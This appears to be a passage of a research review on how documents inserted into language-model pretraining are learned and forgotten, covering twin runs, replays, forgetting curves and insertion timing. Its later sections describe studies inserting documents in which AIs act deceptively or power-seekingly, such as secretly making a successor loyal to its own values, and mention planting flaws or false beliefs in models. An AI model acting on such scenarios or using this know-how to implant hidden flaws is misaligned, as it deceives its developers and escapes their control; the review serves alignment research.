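A complete check would need a training run for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of the ten experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk developed a method that takes less compute, called continual pretraining dependence testing. They train a partly trained checkpoint for a few more steps, with about 1% of the data replaced by material from one experiment, and then measure the outcomes of all ten. They do this for each experiment in turn, and once with all of them together, to produce a table of how much each set of documents changes each outcome.

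The researchers first tried the method on ordinary benchmarks, where they expected to find interactions. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points, so the method can detect interactions of that size. They then found only small, statistically insignificant cross-effects among their own ten experiments, though the method was unsuitable for one of them, which concerned word-for-word memorisation.

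Training for a few steps from one checkpoint could miss interactions that build up slowly over a full run. Bordt and Pawelczyk provide better evidence: in their shared run, they replicated five earlier findings that had originally come from separate training runs. They advise against combining experiments that target similar behaviours or change a large share of the data. Under that advice, a false fact about baking could share a run with an invented biography, but probably not with a second false fact about baking.

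### Replaying part of a run

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni and colleagues saved compute in a different way. They repeated only 500 steps of OLMo 2 1B's training, or 150 steps of the 7B model's, with some documents changed. For comparison, they replayed the same steps with the original documents.

Besides removing documents to prevent learning, the researchers tried to make the model learn facts earlier. They chose questions that the model first answered correctly at a later checkpoint, then moved relevant documents from the later data to earlier in training. Using keyword search to choose the documents, they raised the 7B model's accuracy on such questions from 11.9% to 59.4% on SciQ, a science test, and from 13.6% to 53.7% on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Learning fell when they removed relevant documents and rose when they added them, which is stronger evidence of a causal link than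 either result alone.

In their experiments on simple facts, they also tracked all the questions they had not targeted. Accuracy on these barely changed, so the edits had not simply made the model better or worse overall. Any replay experiment can include this check with almost no extra effort.

The replays cover an early period when the model is learning quickly, and they end after a few hundred steps. They show what the documents did in that period, but not whether the effect would have lasted until the end of pretraining.

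### Changing the training instead of the documents

Twin runs can also share the same inserted texts and differ in something else. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained two 3B models on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts repeated 1 to 128 times. One model learned only to predict text from left to right, while the other also learned to fill in missing middle sections. The researchers balanced the repetition groups by how predictable each excerpt was to a model that had never trained on the books, so the easy excerpts could not end up in one group by chance.

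The left-to-right model gave a high probability to the exact continuation of 3,279 test passages, against 2,230 for the fill-in model. However, the fill-in model saw each copy of an excerpt split at different points, so 128 copies did not give it the same training on any one passage. Von Arx and Dieudonné acknowledge that they cannot trace its exact exposures. When two runs differ in how they present the text as well as in the intended respect, the difference in their results reflects both effects.

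### Larger runs without a twin

Few organisations can afford to train a large model twice. Some have instead used a single run, inserting passages a random number of times and holding out others for comparison. This gives A′(k) − A′(0) but does not measure spillover. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) describes such a design, with groups of 500 book excerpts repeated 1 to 128 times in about 83 billion tokens of training text.

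*Apertus* (2025) applies a similar design to open models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens. When given the start of an inserted passage, both models produced continuations that overlapped with the real text no more than they did for unrelated book passages, even after 128 exposures. Dilution could explain this, but so could the developers' use of a training objective designed to reduce word-for-word recall. The models also appeared to memorise passages from the first 9 trillion tokens better than later ones.

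In *Democratizing AI* (2025), researchers continued training existing Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters on Wikipedia pages. They repeated some pages more than others and held one group out. The original pretraining data may already have included these pages, so the held-out group serves as a baseline, showing how many pages the models could recite before the experiment began.

### Run-to-run noise

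Even identical reruns differ because of GPU noise. Changing the random seed, which determines a model's initial weights and the order of its data, adds more variation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) reports on 45 additional small models trained with new seeds. Training was highly consistent overall, but some runs were clear outliers. If one run in a single pair is an outlier, researchers could mistake the difference for an effect of the inserted documents.

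Giving both twins the same seed may help less than it seems. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the final loss varied across five small models for each source of randomness. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two variances added, the last figure would be about 0.0105. The estimates are rough, but they fit earlier findings that a small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation between runs. Inserted documents are a small disturbance, so twins with the same seed may still diverge.

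Average scores over many tests are much more stable than scores on single tests. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes three versions of a 1.6B model that shared the first 90% of training and used different ordinary text for the rest. Their average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, but their scores on one test of common sense ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. Completely separate runs would probably differ more.

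Two results from the papers on twin runs and replays give a sense of the problem:

- On a small test of pronoun resolution called WSC, the perturbed 1B *Hubble* model scored 4 points above its standard twin after 500 billion tokens and 5 points below it after 100 billion. The insertions are unlikely to have helped in one case and hurt in the other.
- Nadkarni and colleagues chose questions that OLMo 2 had answered correctly at a given checkpoint. When they repeated the preceding steps on identical data, the model got only 78% to 90% of them right. Noise alone changed the answers to between a tenth and a fifth of the questions.

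The best remedy is to train several pairs. With r pairs, the standard error of the average effect is s/√r, where s is the standard deviation of the effect across pairs. A single pair gives no estimate of s. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three pairs to test whether a short stage of synthetic data before ordinary pretraining improves a model. The large gains kept the same sign in every pair, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. One pair would have been enough to detect the large gains, but it could have shown either a gain or a loss in grammar.

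Choosing at random which items to insert partly substitutes for training more pairs. If M′ is a slightly worse model overall, its scores tend to fall on both seen and unseen items, so the difference A′(k) − A′(0) changes little. Random variation on individual items averages out over a large group. One pair is therefore fairly reliable for measuring how well a model learned the inserted items, but not for detecting small changes in general ability.

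### From cause to mechanism

A twin comparison can show that certain documents caused a behaviour, but not how the model produces it. A higher score on inserted questions could reflect a usable fact, a memorised string or familiarity with the format. On WinoGrande, Wei and colleagues inserted some questions in a multiple-choice format, then tested the model on the same questions as sentences to complete. Accuracy fell as the number of copies rose, even though the model had seen the correct answers. The documents clearly affected the model, but did not give it knowledge of the answers that it could use across formats.

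Knowing the cause is still useful for testing tools that look for it. For example, the developers of the OLMo 3 model with planted beliefs built it to test data attribution. Twins also offer a cleaner comparison for model diffing than an earlier checkpoint does, because they learned nearly all of the same things. Some differences between their activations will still be noise. A second run without the inserted documents would show how much two models differ when neither has seen them.

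The evidence from full twin runs also comes from fairly small models. The largest *Hubble* models have 8 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. Bordt and Pawelczyk's largest model has 2.7 billion parameters. All of these are base models, so the comparisons measure the documents' effects before any training as an assistant.

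## How does a model learn an inserted fact, and how fast does it forget it?

Researchers have to measure a model while it trains to find out when the inserted documents changed it and how much of that change had already faded, because comparing finished twins shows only how much the documents changed the model. Chang and colleagues measured theirs after every training step, and much of the later work on learning and forgetting inserted facts builds on their experiment.

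### Ten exposures and 1,800 probes

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about fictional entities and divided the passages into three groups of 40. They trained the model on ten different wordings of each passage in the first group, ten identical copies of each in the second, and one copy of each in the third. Repeated exposures came 100 steps apart. After the insertions, training continued for another 1,500 steps on ordinary text alone.

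The researchers ran this experiment on the early, middle and late checkpoints of OLMo 1B and 7B. Every run used the same ordinary text, which none of the checkpoints had seen, so differences between checkpoints could not come from the surrounding data. One run took about three days on eight A100 GPUs.

Each passage had 15 probes, which are sentences whose last few words the model has to predict. They test three levels of learning:

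- Five exact probes repeat a sentence from the passage, such as one that ends with "significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership".
- Five reworded probes state the same fact differently but end with the same words.
- Five composition probes require the model to combine facts from several sentences.

### Measuring the gain and what remains of it

Let ℓ(q, t) be the log probability the model gives to the final words of probe q at step t. Momentum delays part of an exposure's effect, so Chang and colleagues look for the highest ℓ in the 50 steps after each exposure. They call the step where it occurs the local acquisition maximum, t_LAM.

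Effectivity is the size of the gain from one exposure. For an exposure at step tᵢ,

E(q, i) = ℓ(q, t_LAM) − ℓ(q, tᵢ)

Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the peak that follows the last exposure. If t_pre is the last step before the model first trained on the passage, then

R(q, t) = [ℓ(q, t_LAM + t) − ℓ(q, t_pre)] / [ℓ(q, t_LAM) − ℓ(q, t_pre)]

Suppose the log probability is −10 before the first exposure, −7 at the last peak and −8.2 some time later. The total gain is 3, of which 1.8 remains, so retainability is 0.6. A value of 1 means the model has kept the whole gain, and 0 means it has lost all of it. When a model barely learned a fact, the total gain is close to zero and dividing by it can produce a very large ratio, so the researchers removed outliers before averaging.

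### Small gains that build up

The log probability jumped after each exposure and fell while the model trained on other text. It rose overall because the model kept part of each gain until the next exposure. The jumps were largest on the exact probes and smallest on the composition probes. The first exposure to a passage produced the largest gain, and later gains were roughly equal to one another.

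The 7B model learned more from each exposure than the 1B model, even when both used the same learning rate. The amount of text a model had already seen made no clear difference. A falling learning rate could have hidden an improvement, since the 7B model's rate fell from 0.000280 at the early checkpoint to 0.000101 at the late one. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same constant rate at all three checkpoints, and the later ones still learned no faster.

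The researchers suggest that more pretraining data helps mainly by exposing the model to more facts more often, rather than by making it learn faster. Later research on "knowledge entropy", a measure of how widely a model draws on its stored knowledge, reaches a less favourable conclusion about learning late in training. The comparison also provides little evidence about the very beginning of training, because the 1B model's early checkpoint, after 168 billion tokens, behaved so erratically that the researchers could not fit a forgetting curve to most of its results.

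### How quickly the gains fade

When Chang and colleagues plotted retainability against the logarithm of the number of steps, the points fell close to a straight line:

R(t) ≈ b − a · log t

The slope a is the decay constant, and a larger value means faster forgetting. The table gives the values for the 7B model.

| Passages and probes | Early checkpoint | Middle checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
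| Same wording, exact probes | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Same wording, reworded probes | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Same wording, composition probes | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Different wordings, exact probes | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Different wordings, reworded probes | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Different wordings, composition probes | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The model usually learned to combine facts more slowly than it learned the exact wording, but also forgot this more slowly.

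The model forgot passages repeated in the same wording more slowly at the late checkpoint. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the lower learning rate, which also shrinks the updates that overwrite the fact. Their runs with a constant learning rate support this explanation, because the decay constant for exact probes rose from 0.29 at the early checkpoint to 0.35 at the late one. The later model was therefore no better at keeping facts when the updates were equally large.

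Chang and colleagues also conclude that models forget verbatim repetitions faster than paraphrases. Verbatim repetition produced larger immediate gains on all three types of probe, but by 2,000 steps the two groups had reached similar levels. In the table, models forgot repeated wording faster in seven of nine comparisons. However, the pattern does not hold in their other runs. On exact probes, the 1B model at the middle checkpoint forgot paraphrased passages slightly faster (a decay constant of 0.26, against 0.24 for verbatim ones), and the 7B model trained with a smaller batch forgot both kinds at the same rate (0.31). Researchers still have good reason to vary the wording, but the evidence that it slows forgetting is weak.

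### A worked forgetting example

The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, which we need to interpret these decay constants. Its appendix lists where the fitted lines reach zero, in units of "log(Tokens)". For exact probes on verbatim passages at the middle checkpoint, the value is 11.02. That is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps, in base 10, but would be only about 61,000 tokens with natural logarithms, far less than a single batch of 4.2 million. The logarithm must therefore be base 10, so a decay constant of 0.25 means that the model loses 25 percentage points of the original gain each time the number of steps grows tenfold.

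The line for this case is

R(t) ≈ 0.25 × log₁₀(25,000 / t)

After 100 steps, the model keeps about 60% of the gain (0.25 × log₁₀(250) ≈ 0.60). After 1,000 steps, it keeps about 35%. If the log probability had risen by 3, as in the earlier example, about 1.05 of that would remain after 1,000 steps, so the words would still be nearly three times as probable as before the insertions (e^1.05 ≈ 2.9).

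Chang and colleagues call this relationship a power law, but their fitted curve is logarithmic. A power law has the form R = c · t^(−k) and is a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. The distinction matters because only the logarithmic curve reaches zero. The next table extends both curves from the same values at 100 and 1,000 steps.

| Steps since the last peak | Logarithmic line | Power law |
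|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 20% |
| 25,000 | 0% | 16% |

The researchers measured forgetting for only about 1,500 steps after the last insertion. Over that range the two curves are hard to tell apart, so complete forgetting at 25,000 steps is an extrapolation.

### Measurements over a longer period

Banaei and colleagues have since followed single exposures for much longer. In their repeat of OLMo 2 1B's midtraining, they scored documents at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart and compared each inserted document with a similar held-out one. The first reading came on average 495 steps after the exposure, so it missed the true peak and some of the early forgetting. To compare their results with the two curves above, we can divide each curve by its value at 495 steps and read it at the middle of each range.

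| Steps since exposure | Measured at midtraining | Logarithmic line | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 68% | 72% | 77% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 39% | 41% | 58% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 19% | 15% | 46% |

The logarithmic line fits far better. Part of the agreement must be luck, since the two experiments used different models, learning rates and measures. But the midtraining results suggest that the line is still useful well beyond the period that Chang and colleagues measured. The results do not show whether the gain ever reaches zero.

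Anyone who tested only the final model would have missed this forgetting, because documents inserted early and late in midtraining had almost the same effect by the end. Early documents produced a larger gain at first, but the model forgot more of it. For documents inserted before step 4,000, the first measured gain was 0.0843 per token (in natural-log units), and the model kept 21% of it. For those inserted after step 20,000, the learning rate was much lower, so the first measured gain was only 0.0217, but the model kept 82%. Both groups ended with a gain of about 0.018. These differences might not cancel out under another learning-rate schedule, so researchers who study forgetting should save and test checkpoints throughout the run.

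### Batch size and learning rate

Chang and colleagues also reduced the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128. For exact probes on verbatim passages at the middle checkpoint, the point of complete forgetting then came at 2.8 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. They concluded that larger batches make a model more resistant to forgetting.

Most of this difference comes from counting in tokens. The smaller batch needs 16 times as many steps to cover the same text, and the model changes at every step. The estimate counted in steps fell from about 25,000 to 10,750, a factor of 2.3 instead of 37. The small-batch runs also began without the saved optimizer state, which made their first steps unstable and may explain some of the remaining difference.

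*Octen-WebGR* (2026) separates the two ways of counting in an experiment on language models that learn to retrieve web pages by generating their addresses. The researchers varied the batch size from half to four times the original and found that forgetting followed the learning rate summed over all steps. For a fixed value of this sum, the smaller model kept 67% to 72% of its gain across batch sizes, and the larger model kept 65% to 66%. A larger batch therefore lets a model read more text for the same amount of forgetting, but hardly changes how much it forgets per step. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports less forgetting with larger batches, but in a tiny network trained on 40 data points.

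The same rule helps explain the slower forgetting at OLMo's late checkpoint. The learning rate there is 0.000101, compared with 0.000237 at the middle checkpoint, so the model needs about 2.3 times as many steps to accumulate the same total.

### The learnability threshold and spacing

If a model loses the whole gain from one exposure before it sees the fact again, the gains can't accumulate. Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest interval between exposures at which they still can. They argue that this threshold explains why models learn popular facts but not rare ones, however long they train. If the threshold were 105 billion tokens, a fact would need to appear at least 14 times, evenly spaced, in 1.5 trillion training tokens for the gains to accumulate.

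A rough calculation shows how strongly the interval should matter. Suppose that the gain from each exposure fades along the fitted line and that the gains simply add up. In a long run, the amount left just before each new exposure, measured in single-exposure gains, would be:

- about 27 with an exposure every 100 steps
- about 2.4 with an exposure every 1,000 steps
- about 0.12 with an exposure every 10,000 steps
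- zero with an exposure every 25,000 steps or more.

A real model could not reach the first figure, because a log probability cannot rise above zero. Chang and colleagues did not test intervals near the threshold, and they caution that the real value may differ from their estimate and vary between facts. If forgetting never becomes complete, there is no sharp threshold, although knowledge of rare facts would still build up very slowly.

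The assumption that gains add up has good support. When Banaei and colleagues varied how many times they inserted scientific papers, the average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 for one copy to 0.7258 for 32. Spacing made little difference. Four copies had an effect of 0.0802 when spread across midtraining and 0.0757 when packed into 1% of the run. The packed group contained only 60 pairs of documents, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

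These results suggest that a researcher with a fixed number of copies should focus less on the exact intervals than on the learning rate at each exposure and the amount of training that follows. Widening the intervals over time might still help. *FOREVER* (2026) compared schedules for repeating old training data as a model learned new tasks. With the same total amount of repetition, intervals that grew longer worked better than equal or shrinking ones, because forgetting is fastest at first. None of these studies tested such a schedule on facts inserted during pretraining.

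### Facts too rare to be worth storing

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested rare facts directly and found a threshold with a different cause. They mixed synthetic biographies with web text and trained open research models from the Pythia family. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the data or less. Above 30%, its accuracy rose steadily. Longer training did not help. At 20%, the model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

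Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Suppose a model can store M bits, and its loss on web text falls with capacity as C + A · M^(−α). One more bit spent on web text then lowers the loss by about A · α · M^(−α−1). One more bit spent on a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to f, the fact's frequency in the training data. Storing the fact is worthwhile only if its benefit is larger, so the minimum frequency is

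f_min ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The measured α on web text was about 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. In a separate test with biographies of varying frequency, the observed exponent was 1.152, so doubling model size lowers the minimum frequency by a factor of about 2.2.

This threshold depends on how useful a fact is to the model compared with everything else it could learn, whereas Chang and colleagues' threshold depends on how fast the model forgets. Both theories imply that training for longer at the same low frequency will not teach the fact. Gu and colleagues have more direct evidence because they trained models on both sides of the threshold. But most of their models were small and the biographies they used were very uniform, so the exact percentages are unlikely to apply to a few documents planted in a 7B model.

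Their two remedies are useful for planted content. The first is to insert fewer facts and repeat each one more often. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of 1.28 million biographies, but accuracy reached 37% when the researchers kept only half of them. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was still almost zero.

The second remedy is to add very short statements of the facts, so that each fact appears more often in the same number of tokens. Gu and colleagues reduced Wikipedia biographies to a name, birth date and occupation and mixed these lines with the full texts. Adding short lines equal to 10% of the original biography tokens roughly quadrupled the number of facts learned, and adding 30% raised it about twentyfold. Short statements probably work best as a supplement to varied documents, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues' models overfitted quickly when trained only on outlines.

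### The plateau before a model learns individual facts

A model that starts from random weights also has to learn how to recall facts in general. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues studied this in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), using a small transformer trained only on biographies of invented people. They tested the model on each person's details with sentence patterns it had never seen for that person.

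Learning had three phases. The model first learned which answers were common, such as which cities appeared often as birthplaces. Its performance then plateaued at the level achievable from these frequencies alone. It began to connect individual people with their details only after this plateau, whose length was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data.

During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns that link a question about a person to the name. Until these exist, the training signal from a wrongly predicted birthplace spreads over irrelevant words instead of reaching the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new model with attention patterns copied from another model's checkpoints. The new model learned without a plateau when the patterns came from after the other model's plateau, but patterns from very early in training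 made it learn more slowly than untrained ones did.

This probably explains why Chang and colleagues saw gains immediately after each insertion. OLMo had already been trained on at least 168 billion tokens and could presumably recall facts about named entities. If facts are inserted from the first token of pretraining, the earliest copies will probably teach the model little about them.

When some people appeared more often than others, the model developed the recall patterns sooner, which shortened the plateau, but too much imbalance led to overfitting. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally worked best.

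Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned finished models on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models had forgotten much of what they had learned about the original people and had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in the original biographies reduced the forgetting but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns stayed stable, so the researchers attribute the forgetting to changes in the feed-forward layers, where models appear to store many of their facts.

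### From higher probability to a correct answer

Chang and colleagues measured probabilities and did not test whether the model could produce the facts in its own text. In the earlier example, a rise in log probability from −10 to −7 makes the right words 20 times as likely, but their probability is still below 0.1%.

Bordt and Pawelczyk estimated how much inserted text a model needs to produce correct answers. They took four of Chang and colleagues' texts and generated 10,000 paraphrases of each. Reaching 25% accuracy took about 6.5 million tokens per text, or 0.003% of the training data. Their software inserted 0.1 to 0.8 million tokens every 1,000 steps and had to continue throughout the run as the target rose and earlier gains faded. Better documents may need fewer tokens, because a small model wrote the paraphrases and they may contain less information than natural text.

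The type of question also affects when a fact appears to have been learned. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models become able to recall a fact and to recognise it at different points in training, and that the order is the same across model families and sizes. Researchers tracking an inserted fact should therefore test both whether the model can produce the answer and whether it can tell if a given answer is correct.

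## Does it matter how early in pretraining the content goes in?

Models gradually forget text that they no longer see, so a fact inserted late in pretraining should be more likely to remain in the finished model than one inserted early. Most of the evidence on facts supports this. But in experiments on behaviour, which insert documents about how AI systems act, starting early seems to work better. In the main experiment of this kind, however, the early-start model was also trained on eleven times as much inserted text.

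### The same texts at different times

Wei and colleagues tested timing by training six more 1B *Hubble* models on 100 billion tokens. The inserted texts appeared only in the first or only in the second half of training for two models, and in a single quarter for the other four. Each window contained the full set of texts with the usual number of copies, so total exposure was equal, but the copies were closer together in shorter windows. A quarter of the run has 12,000 steps, so a text with 256 copies appeared about once every 47 steps, four times as often as when the copies were spread over the whole run.

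A model that saw the texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end. A model that saw them only in the last quarter memorised more than one that saw them throughout, and more of the text could be extracted from it.

Wei and colleagues also tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, using items repeated 256 times. They measured the probability the model assigned to Wikipedia passages, and how often it preferred an inserted sentence to a paraphrase it had never seen. In all four quarter-length runs, both measures rose until the insertions ended and then declined. The first-quarter model had therefore learned the texts and later lost them.

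A simple formula separates the reasons why timing could matter. Let gᵢ be the gain from exposure i, which occurs at step tᵢ, and let R(s) be the share of a gain that remains s steps later. If the gains add up, the effect at the final step T is

effect ≈ g₁·R(T − t₁) + … + gₙ·R(T − tₙ)

All six runs have the same number of exposures, n. The gain from each exposure depends partly on the learning rate, which fell from 0.0004 to 0.00004 along a cosine curve. Adding up the learning rate over the steps gives a rough measure of how much training happened in each quarter and how much remained after it.

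| Insertion window | Share of the summed learning rate in the window | Steps after the window | Share of the summed learning rate after the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 40% | 36,000 | 60% |
| Second quarter | 35% | 24,000 | 25% |
| Third quarter | 19% | 12,000 | 7% |
| Last quarter | 7% | 0 | 0% |

Each exposure in the last quarter of pretraining changed the weights much less than one in the first quarter, but the late texts were the ones the model retained, because it had less time to forget them.

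The comparison between the first and last quarters is the most informative because both density and exposure were equal. The first-quarter model had a further disadvantage because it started from random weights and still had to learn how to recall facts. Each window had only one run, and all six models were small.

Other experiments found less benefit from late insertion. In Banaei and colleagues' repeat of OLMo's midtraining, early and late documents had almost the same final effect. That model was already well trained when the insertions began, and midtraining is short, so a document's position may matter less there than in a full pretraining run. The *Apertus* models appeared to memorise early passages better than late ones, but they recited so little of either that the comparison is weak evidence.

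Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive text early in training so that the model forgets it. A researcher who wants the model to retain a planted fact should insert it late, or keep inserting it until training ends.

### Do models become worse at learning new facts?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* that models learn new facts less easily as pretraining continues, and that the cause lies in the feed-forward layers. If they are right, inserting content late could have a disadvantage.

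A feed-forward layer contains a large set of memory vectors v₁, …, vₘ. For each token, it computes a coefficient for every vector and adds up the results:

FFN(x) = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ

Knowledge entropy measures how evenly a model uses these vectors. Kim and colleagues average the absolute size of each coefficient over the tokens of 2,000 training sequences, then divide by the total so that the averages in a layer sum to one. If pᵢ is the resulting share for vector i, the layer's entropy is

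H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and the model's knowledge entropy is the sum over its layers. A layer with four memory vectors used equally has an entropy of 1.39 (with natural logarithms). If one vector has a share of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17.

The coefficients also affect learning. When the model trains on a token, the update to each memory vector is proportional to its coefficient. If a few vectors have large coefficients for most text, learning new facts repeatedly overwrites those vectors.

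Knowledge entropy fell steadily during the pretraining of OLMo 1B and 7B, but the decline was small in absolute terms. In the 1B model, it fell by less than 1, from about 144. Perfectly even use of the vectors in every layer would give about 144.2 (16 layers × ln 8,192). The drop is equivalent to each layer using at most about 6% fewer vectors on average, although the last layer changed more than the others.

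To test whether this affects learning, Kim and colleagues continued training OLMo checkpoints on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts. They mixed in Chang and colleagues' fictional passages, some of them once and others in ten different wordings. Acquisition is the percentage improvement in the model's log probability on questions about the passages. Forgetting is the percentage drop in its average score on six general benchmarks, so it measures the loss of older abilities, not of the inserted facts. The table shows the results for OLMo 1B at two peak learning rates.

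| Pretraining steps completed | Acquisition at 0.0004 | Acquisition at 0.0001 | Forgetting at 0.0004 | Forgetting at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 25.2% | 21.6% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| 369,000 | 24.8% | 23.0% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| 554,000 | 21.4% | 23.7% | 17.0% | 4.6% |
| 738,000 (end) | 18.8% | 22.6% | 19.5% | 7.3% |

At the higher rate, which was the main setting, later checkpoints learned less and forgot more. Passages shown to the final checkpoint only once were less probable at the end of the experiment than before it.

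Kim and colleagues also tried to reverse the decline. In the final checkpoint, they scaled up the weights that produce the smallest half of the memory vectors' coefficients. The altered model generally learned more and forgot less, which supports a causal role for knowledge entropy. But it still did worse than an ordinary mid-training checkpoint with similar entropy, and the same change tended to harm earlier checkpoints, so low entropy is probably only part of the explanation.

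### Why two studies of OLMo disagree

Chang and colleagues had found that the immediate gain from each exposure was about the same at early, middle and late checkpoints. The two studies shared an author, Minjoon Seo, and much the same fictional passages, but their measurements and training methods differed.

Chang and colleagues measured the peak soon after each exposure, while Kim and colleagues measured the probability at the end of 1,600 steps, after some of the gains had faded. Both results can be true if later checkpoints learn equally fast but forget faster at a given learning rate. Chang and colleagues saw this pattern in their runs with a constant learning rate.

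The learning rate seems to matter most. By the end of pretraining, OLMo's rate had fallen to its lowest level, and Kim and colleagues raised it abruptly to 0.0004 in their main experiment. At 0.0001, acquisition barely varied between checkpoints and was slightly higher at the last than at the earliest. At 0.001, acquisition fell from 17.3% at the earliest checkpoint to 5.0% at the last.

The type of surrounding text also contributed. Acquisition differed by 6.4 percentage points between the earliest and final checkpoints when that text was biomedical, but by 3.4 points when it was general web text closer to OLMo's original data. Chang and colleagues used OLMo's usual kind of text.

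A finished base model can therefore still learn inserted facts well if the learning rate is low and the replay data resembles its pretraining text. Damage to older abilities is harder to avoid, since even at the lower rate, the final checkpoint's benchmark scores fell three times as much as the earliest checkpoint's.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) studied whether a model's behaviour depends on the text about AI in its training data. The researchers trained 6.9B-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and inserted synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. In some documents the AI chose a safe and honest action (aligned), and in others a deceptive or power-seeking one (misaligned).

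They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designs its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. For 2,671 of the scenarios, language models had written thousands of documents about similar situations, in forms such as news articles, research papers and film summaries. The other 1,503 scenarios had no matching documents and tested whether the effect generalised.

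Tice and colleagues compared three insertion schedules:

- throughout pretraining and midtraining, at about 1% of the tokens (5.5 billion synthetic tokens in total)
- during midtraining only, at the same 1% (500 million synthetic tokens)
- after midtraining, in 1 billion tokens of continued pretraining, half synthetic documents and half replay data (again 500 million synthetic tokens).

All models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the scenarios with matching documents. The post-trained results come from tests without a system prompt, the standing instruction that tells an assistant how to act.

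| Insertion schedule | Aligned documents, base model | Aligned documents, after post-training | Misaligned documents, base model | Misaligned documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Continued pretraining only | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

In the base models, inserting the documents later had a larger effect for both kinds, as it did for facts in *Hubble*. After post-training, the model trained on aligned documents throughout did best.

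Its lead over the continued-pretraining model was small. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, it chose misaligned actions 9.3% of the time, compared with 9.4% for the continued-pretraining model. The lead was larger on scenarios without matching documents, at 1.6 to 3.9 percentage points depending on the system prompt. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, and their error bars cover only the wording of the questions, so a difference of this size could come from variation between training runs. Adding one eleventh as much synthetic text in a late stage therefore gave most of the benefit.

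Inserting the misaligned documents late made the assistant more misaligned than the model without any synthetic documents, but inserting them throughout made it less misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with long exposure to bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. They could not explain why the same model's misalignment also fell sharply early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on these documents. Researchers who want to plant a flaw in a model could get the opposite result if they start at the first token.

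The tests also cover a narrow kind of behaviour. Each scenario was a single multiple-choice question, and many scenarios closely resembled the documents. Replacing the documents with long fictional stories about good AI characters made the effect much weaker. Aligned documents also did not protect models from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful advice makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

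### A persona from the first token

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii, Singhal and colleagues found a clearer advantage for starting early. They appended short moral reflections to ordinary pretraining documents instead of adding separate documents. The reflections express the values of a consistent assistant character, which comments on harmful text in the document and explains its view.

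The first experiments used models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, with reflections on 10% of the documents. After post-training, the researchers measured how often adversarial prompts made the models comply with harmful requests. Adding reflections from the first token reduced the average success rate of these attacks to 1.7%, 63% lower than for a model without reflections. Adding them in midtraining did slightly worse, but some of the confidence intervals overlapped, and success rates were already so low that there was little room for improvement. The full study went up to 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and starting at the first token again did better than starting near the end.

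If the share of documents with reflections stays the same, a model trained on them from the first token also gets many more reflections than one trained on them only in the last part of training. If the first model does better, the cause could be the larger number of reflections, the earlier start or both.

### Exposure, recency and later learning

Few of these comparisons change only the timing.

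| Comparison | Equal amount of inserted text? | Equal density? | Which had the larger effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hubble*, first against last quarter | Yes | Yes | Last quarter |
| *Hubble*, last quarter against throughout | Yes | No, four times denser in the last quarter | Last quarter |
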